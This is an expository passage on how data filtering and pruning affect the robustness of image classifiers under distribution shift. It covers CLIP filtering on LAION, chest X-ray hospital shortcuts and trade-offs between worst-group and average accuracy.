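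Choosing images that resemble ImageNet can favour performance on ImageNet over performance on shifted test sets. With a pool of 1.28 billion image-text pairs, the image-based filter gave better results than the text-based one on ImageNet (57.2% against 56.1%) but worse results on the shifted sets (45.4% against 46.5%). A drawing captioned "sketch of a dog" passes the text-based filter but may look too unlike ImageNet's photographs to pass the image-based one.

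Strict filtering also needs a large pool. From a pool of only 12.8 million pairs, the combined filter kept 1.4 million, and the model trained on them scored 4.5% on the shifted sets. Filtering by CLIP score alone kept 3.8 million pairs and produced a model that scored 5.5%.

### Training a network to filter

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, found no relationship between a CLIP model's ImageNet performance and how well it filters training data. Some models with about 30% lower ImageNet performance than OpenAI's CLIP were equally good at filtering.

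The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues took 10 million good image-caption pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered web data. The resulting models' ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as a small share of the data was unfiltered. A plausible reason is that a filter has to detect captions that don't match their images, and training on mismatched pairs makes it more likely to accept them.

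The best filter in "Data Filtering Networks" was a small CLIP model trained on 357 million image-text pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuned on ImageNet and two captioning datasets. The 15% of DataComp's pool that it scored highest became DFN-2B. Training on DFN-2B instead of DataComp-1B raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points but raised accuracy on the distribution-shifted test sets by only 0.9 points.

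Fang and colleagues also tested whether ImageNet is more useful for training the filter or the final model. Adding ImageNet to the final model's training data greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but did not help on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R. Using ImageNet to fine-tune the filter improved results on ImageNet and on all the shifted sets. The filter selected more relevant pairs, but they still came from the varied web pool.

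### Removing images that resemble the tests

Unlike ImageNet, LAION contains many sketches, including near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's success might therefore come from training on images very similar to the test images.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by pruning. They started with 200 million LAION pairs, after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. Their procedure had three steps:

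1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity with CLIP embeddings.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
3. Train a new CLIP model on the rest.

After pruning, LAION contained no images closer to the test images than those in ImageNet. The table shows accuracy before pruning, after pruning for that row's test set, and after pruning for all six test sets at once.

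| Test set | Images removed for this set | Before | Pruned for this set | Pruned for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.3 million | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet validation | 0.4 million | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |

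Accuracy dropped substantially only on sketches and artistic renditions, and even there most of it remained. The pruned CLIP model scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, while an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so the pruned model's effective robustness was still about 31 points. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

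Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed the LAION images *least* similar to the six test sets. With 100 million images left, average accuracy on those sets was 50.7%, the same as with 200 million and close to the 51.1% from the full 400 million. A 100-million-image subset made by removing near-duplicates averaged 43.7%.

The selection used the test images themselves, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of LAION is useless. Mayilvahanan and colleagues do not recommend the subset as a replacement for general pruning methods. When they removed images unlike ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet's validation set, accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers fell in several cases. Choosing data for a known target works well for that target, as it did with the hand-made subsets for wildlife cameras.

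### Removing a whole visual style

Pruning near-copies of the test images can leave other images in the same style in the training data. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes very similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and houses, so the model can still learn what sketches look like. After pruning for all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics.

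Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, depending mainly on whether fine textures were visible. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, set strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a domain belonged there. The classifiers identified about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The team also removed images from the wrong domain from the test sets.

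The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets for CLIP models trained on about 57 million images each.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images was slightly higher than with random LAION images. The strict classifiers also left out many ambiguous images, but putting renditions back (middle row) restored the lost accuracy, so the missing ambiguous images can't be the main cause. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales.

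They present this as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. CLIP needs training examples in the style of the test images, but not a close match for each image. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are therefore not out-of-distribution (OOD) in style for a model trained on LAION. Whether a test set is OOD depends on the training set, and outsiders can't check this when a developer keeps the data private.

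On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the CLIP model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as one trained on ordinary LAION data. Training on varied photographs seems to be enough for robustness to changes in viewpoint and setting, but not to a change from photographs to drawings.

These results also qualify the warning about mixing sources. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Web filters should therefore avoid removing an entire style, even a rare one that contributes little to ImageNet accuracy.

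Web data may still cover some domains poorly. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, warns that models that perform well in-distribution may degrade sharply on medical images, charts or screenshots.

### When a second hospital does harm

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how adding data from a second hospital affects the worst-group accuracy of chest X-ray classifiers. Adding data from the place where a model will be used seems like the safest way to prepare for a distribution shift, and earlier research had found that combining X-rays from two hospitals improved average accuracy. They trained classifiers for nine labels on one of four datasets, each treated as a hospital, then added a second dataset. They tested both versions on both hospitals, with a group for each combination of hospital and diagnosis.

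Adding X-rays from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though part of the test data came from that same hospital.

The cause appears to be a spurious correlation that exists in neither dataset alone. Edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, is present in 26.0% of the X-rays in a dataset called CheXpert but only 1.2% of those in PadChest. The approximate numbers in the combined data are:

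| | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Edema | 49,900 | 1,200 |
| No edema | 142,100 | 98,800 |

In the combined CheXpert and PadChest data, CheXpert supplies 66% of the X-rays but 98% of those with edema. Knowing the source doesn't help predict a patient's diagnosis within either dataset, but in the combined data, a model that recognises PadChest images can predict "no edema" for all of them and be right almost 99% of the time, while missing every PadChest patient who has it.

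Neural networks can easily recognise the source of an image. One network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from an 8-by-8-pixel patch at the centre of the image. Classifiers trained only to detect disease also produced embeddings that almost perfectly separated the hospitals, including ones absent from their training data.

The errors suggest that the models used this information. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on the groups that the hospital shortcut classifies correctly and fell on those it gets wrong. The other ten may have a different cause, such as a lower overall disease rate that made the model predict disease less often.

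Harm was more likely when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original, but it also depended on the disease. Extra data almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and usually hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so the model gains more from using the hospital as a clue. This resembles the finding that a line drawn on hard images creates a stronger shortcut than the same line on easy ones, although the two diseases differ in more than difficulty.

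The larger dataset partly offset the harm from adding a second hospital's X-rays. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of X-rays the same as for one hospital, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of settings.

They then balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. For edema in the example above, this would mean keeping only about 3,500 of PadChest's 98,800 X-rays without edema. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, balancing improved on the unbalanced combination in 45, but a single hospital was still better in 14. Where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded so much data.

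Balancing may also fail for reasons other than lost data. Equal disease rates remove the overall correlation between hospital and diagnosis, but the two can still be related among X-rays that look alike if the hospital can't be fully determined from the image. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the atelectasis classifiers' embeddings were also the least reliable for identifying the hospital.

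## What robustness costs in average accuracy

A method that improves a model's worst group usually lowers its average accuracy. If group g makes up a share p_g of the data and the model's accuracy on it is a_g, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,a_g$$

Suppose bias-conflicting examples make up 5% of the data, and pruning raises accuracy on them by 30 points but lowers accuracy on the other 95% by 6 points. The gain adds 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points to the average and the loss subtracts 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 points, so the average falls by 4.2 points. The average would avoid falling only if accuracy on the majority dropped by no more than about 1.6 points.

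The same model can gain average accuracy on other data. If bias-conflicting examples make up a share q of the data where the model is used, the average changes by 30q − 6(1 − q) points, which is a gain once q exceeds one sixth. Most papers weight the groups by their training shares, which assumes that the spurious correlation will be just as strong in use, the situation in which robustness matters least.

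### Gains and losses in the same experiments

The table shows accuracy before and after pruning in three papers. Mulchandani and Kim removed the hardest bias-aligning examples. Vysogorets and colleagues used DRoP, which keeps more examples from classes with high error rates. Jain and colleagues used D3M to help one difficult group within one ImageNet class at a time. Only changes within a row are meaningful.

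| Method and dataset | Average accuracy | Worst group or class |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest bias-aligning removed, Waterbirds | 98.1% → 92.5% | 74.8% → 90.9% |
| Hardest bias-aligning removed, MultiNLI | 82.8% → 81.1% | 65.9% → 75.9% |
| DRoP, CIFAR-10, 50% kept | 92.8% → 89.5% | 84.8% → 85.9% |
| DRoP, CIFAR-100, 80% kept | 70.0% → 68.0% | 35.8% → 40.3% |
| DRoP, CIFAR-100, 50% kept | 70.0% → 63.7% | 35.8% → 45.4% |
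| DRoP, TinyImageNet, 50% kept | 61.6% → 51.3% | 17.8% → 20.0% |
| D3M, ImageNet, red wolves with a red coat | 64.0% → 63.7% | 22.6% → 52.4% |
| D3M, ImageNet, strawberries not on a plate | 64.0% → 63.9% | 35.6% → 51.9% |

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose by almost six points for each point of average accuracy lost, and on Waterbirds by almost three. On TinyImageNet, DRoP lowered average accuracy by more than ten points and raised worst-class accuracy by about two. Vysogorets and colleagues report that removing half of CIFAR-100 reduced average accuracy by under 6%, but the drop in their detailed results is 6.3 points.

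On Waterbirds, nearly all of the loss in average accuracy must have come from birds on their usual background, which make up 95% of the weighted average. After pruning, every group scored at least 90.9% and the average was 92.5%, so accuracy on these birds was about 92% to 93%. By the same arithmetic, it had been 98% to 99% before pruning, so it fell by roughly five to seven points. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, which are 1.2% of the training set, its 16-point gain added only 0.2 points to the average.

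On ImageNet, each D3M repair lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but overall accuracy is a weak test when a repair targets one class. One class supplies only 0.1% of the test images, so the improvement on red wolves added about 0.02 points. The rest of the change comes from the other 999 classes, which D3M's score did not protect because Jain and colleagues considered only the target class when they weighted the losses. If these drops in accuracy added up, repairing 20 classes would lower overall accuracy by two to five points.

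Jain and colleagues report balanced accuracy (the mean of the group accuracies) for the four group benchmarks, and this measure can rise while average accuracy falls. On Waterbirds, balanced accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.5%, a total of 32 points over the four groups. The group that had been worst gained at least 29 of those points, so the other three gained at most three combined. If accuracy on landbirds on water rose by more than that, accuracy on birds on their usual background fell.

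### Why the average falls

Pruning can lower average accuracy in three ways. The model may stop using a feature that predicts the class in the original data, it may have too few examples to learn from, or the groups that lost most of their examples may carry most of the weight in the average.

How much average accuracy a model loses by ignoring a predictive feature depends on how well it can use the core feature. Suppose a model can classify birds correctly 90% of the time from their shape and 95% of the time from the background, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the background is more often right. A model that relies on the background is 95% accurate on average but misclassifies every bird on an unusual background, while one that relies on shape is 90% accurate on every group. Robustness therefore lowers average accuracy by five points, and more photographs would help only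 if the model learned to recognize shapes better from them. If it could classify 97% of birds correctly from shape, relying on shape would give the best average and worst-group accuracy, so robustness would not lower average accuracy.

Some of the loss in average accuracy on Waterbirds was probably avoidable. In Mulchandani and Kim's comparison, retraining only the last layer on balanced training data gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% and an average of 97.0%, 1.1 points below ERM. That method learns its features from all the images, while their pruned model was trained only on the images that remained. Their pruning also made the two classes equal in size, so the model could not learn that landbirds are about three times as common as waterbirds. In their CelebA task, where the shortcut was weak, pruning hardly changed overall accuracy.

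Newer models face the same trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Fine-tuning on a larger share of examples with misleading cues raised accuracy on kinds of misleading cue absent from the fine-tuning data, but lowered accuracy on ordinary examples.

When DRoP discards half of CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, most of the drop in average accuracy comes from having fewer examples, as a comparison with random subsets of the same size shows. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell by 5.2 points with random pruning and 6.3 with DRoP, so changing the class proportions accounted for only 1.1 points. On TinyImageNet, it fell by 8.0 points with random pruning and 10.3 with DRoP, a difference of 2.3.

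DRoP's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell steeply when it kept 40% of the data or less, and much of that decline comes from how the average is weighted. For example, suppose ERM scores 99% on bias-aligning birds and 75% on the others, while a heavily pruned model scores 85% and 93%. With training weights of 95% and 5%, the average is 97.8% for ERM and 85.4% for the pruned model. The two kinds of bird are equally common in the test set, where the unweighted average is 87% for ERM and 89% for the pruned model. Both averages include the pruned model's 14-point loss on bias-aligning birds, but the first gives those birds a weight of 95% and the second gives them 50%.

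### In-distribution and OOD accuracy often rise together

Accuracy and robustness do not conflict under many natural shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was strong across architectures, training settings, training durations and training set sizes. It was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals.

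This is probably because these shifts are mild. If most features that help on the original photographs also help on the new ones, a model that learns them better improves on both. A pruning method that lowers accuracy on the original test set by leaving too little data will therefore probably lower it on the shifted test set too. Randomly pruning ImageNet, for example, lowers both accuracies without changing effective robustness.

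A strong spurious feature can reverse the relation. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove this for a linear regression that can use core features and a spurious one. Suppose the core features alone predict a number y with a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. The spurious feature equals y plus noise, and the noise has a variance of 0.25 in the training distribution and 4 in the shifted one. The best combination for the training distribution puts a weight of 0.2 on the core prediction and 0.8 on the spurious feature. The error in distribution is then

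$$0.2^2 \times 1 + 0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.2$$

and the error out of distribution is

$$0.2^2 \times 1 + 0.8^2 \times 4 = 2.6$$

Adding the spurious feature makes the model five times better by one measure and 2.6 times worse by the other.

To look for such reversals in real data, Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although their in-distribution accuracies differed only slightly. They then trained more classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features, which produced a wider range of accuracies. Across this range, OOD accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

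The reversal disappeared when they plotted only the models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one graph. They argue that earlier studies missed it by comparing too narrow a range of models. They also found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

Teney and colleagues do not know how common reversals are. A reversal among one set of models also does not limit what other methods can achieve. Methods that use extra knowledge about Camelyon17 have exceeded both the highest in-distribution accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

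### Reversals hidden inside a benchmark

A benchmark where the two accuracies rise together overall can still contain many examples for which they do not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data.
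2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
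|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects from four photograph collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in four visual styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was +0.86 over the whole OOD set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. The signs can differ because accuracy on the whole set is a weighted average of accuracy on its parts. If one model is two points worse than another on 77% of the images and 20 points better on the other 23%, it is 3.1 points better overall.

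A search through so many examples could find a reversal by chance, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples, so neither general difficulty nor wrong labels can explain the reversals. When the search and the final test used different families of networks, the reversal on the X-rays weakened but remained.

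The evidence that spurious features cause the reversals is less direct. A pleural (lung-lining) condition appeared in 68% of a selected set of X-rays, compared with 61% of the full set. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those left out included centred bobcats in daylight. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried to describe the subsets automatically with language and vision models, but the results were inconsistent.

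They also tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets. The correlations on the selected examples were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have already trained on the public datasets, and if not, both test sets are new to the models.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together lack the harmful changes in spurious correlation that they are supposed to test. If so, a pruning method that removes a shortcut could look useless on such a benchmark, because it would lower average accuracy without a visible gain in robustness.

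### Choosing the kept fraction and the model

In every row of the first table, average accuracy was highest without pruning. A developer who used average validation accuracy to choose how much data to keep would therefore have kept all of it each time.

A developer with group labels for the validation set can measure each group's accuracy after keeping different fractions of the training data, then weight the groups by the proportions expected in use. If those proportions are uncertain, it helps to look at both average and worst-group accuracy. On CIFAR-100, going from 80% kept to 50% with DRoP lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points and raised worst-class accuracy by 5.1, which could be worthwhile. Pruning further to 30% lowered the average to 57.2% and the worst class to 34.3%, so there was no reason to prune that far. Results on TinyImageNet were less regular. Keeping 80% was worse than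 keeping everything on both measures, but keeping 50% improved worst-class accuracy.

A developer can check the chosen method by also training on a random subset of each size. If the random subset lowers average accuracy by nearly as much, the developer should keep more data or reweight the full dataset instead.

Having only a few labeled examples per group can make validation results misleading. In the experiments in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most datasets had only two validation examples in each minority group. Validation results overestimated test accuracy and sometimes led to choosing the wrong settings. With two examples, a model that is right 60% of the time has a 36% chance of classifying both correctly. Among ten such models with independent errors, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score.

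Choosing a model without any OOD validation data is harder. In-distribution accuracy is a reasonable guide when the shift is mild, but a developer may not know whether the shift is mild. On Waterbirds, Teney and colleagues found that the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was often a poor choice for OOD accuracy. Studies that keep only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy will miss any less accurate model that was more robust.

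Methods that predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels do not fill this gap. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on datasets where groups came from a strong spurious correlation, which is where a developer would most want to know whether pruning had worked. They did much better on individual classes of PACS, where the average rank correlation between predicted and real accuracy was 0.64 to 0.79.

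Worst-class accuracy requires only class labels and is a better guide than average accuracy on several group benchmarks. But it can reveal a shortcut only if the validation data contain examples that contradict it. In the CelebA task, a validation set drawn from the same source as the training set would contain no women with glasses, so a model that labelled every woman with glasses as a man could still get a perfect score. Mulchandani and Kim did no tuning in their weak-shortcut experiments, but a developer using their method would still have to decide how many examples to remove.

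Collecting some counterexamples for validation may be worth the effort even when there are too few to train on. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 80%, an estimate from two examples has a standard error of 28 percentage points, while an estimate from 50 has a standard error of about 6.
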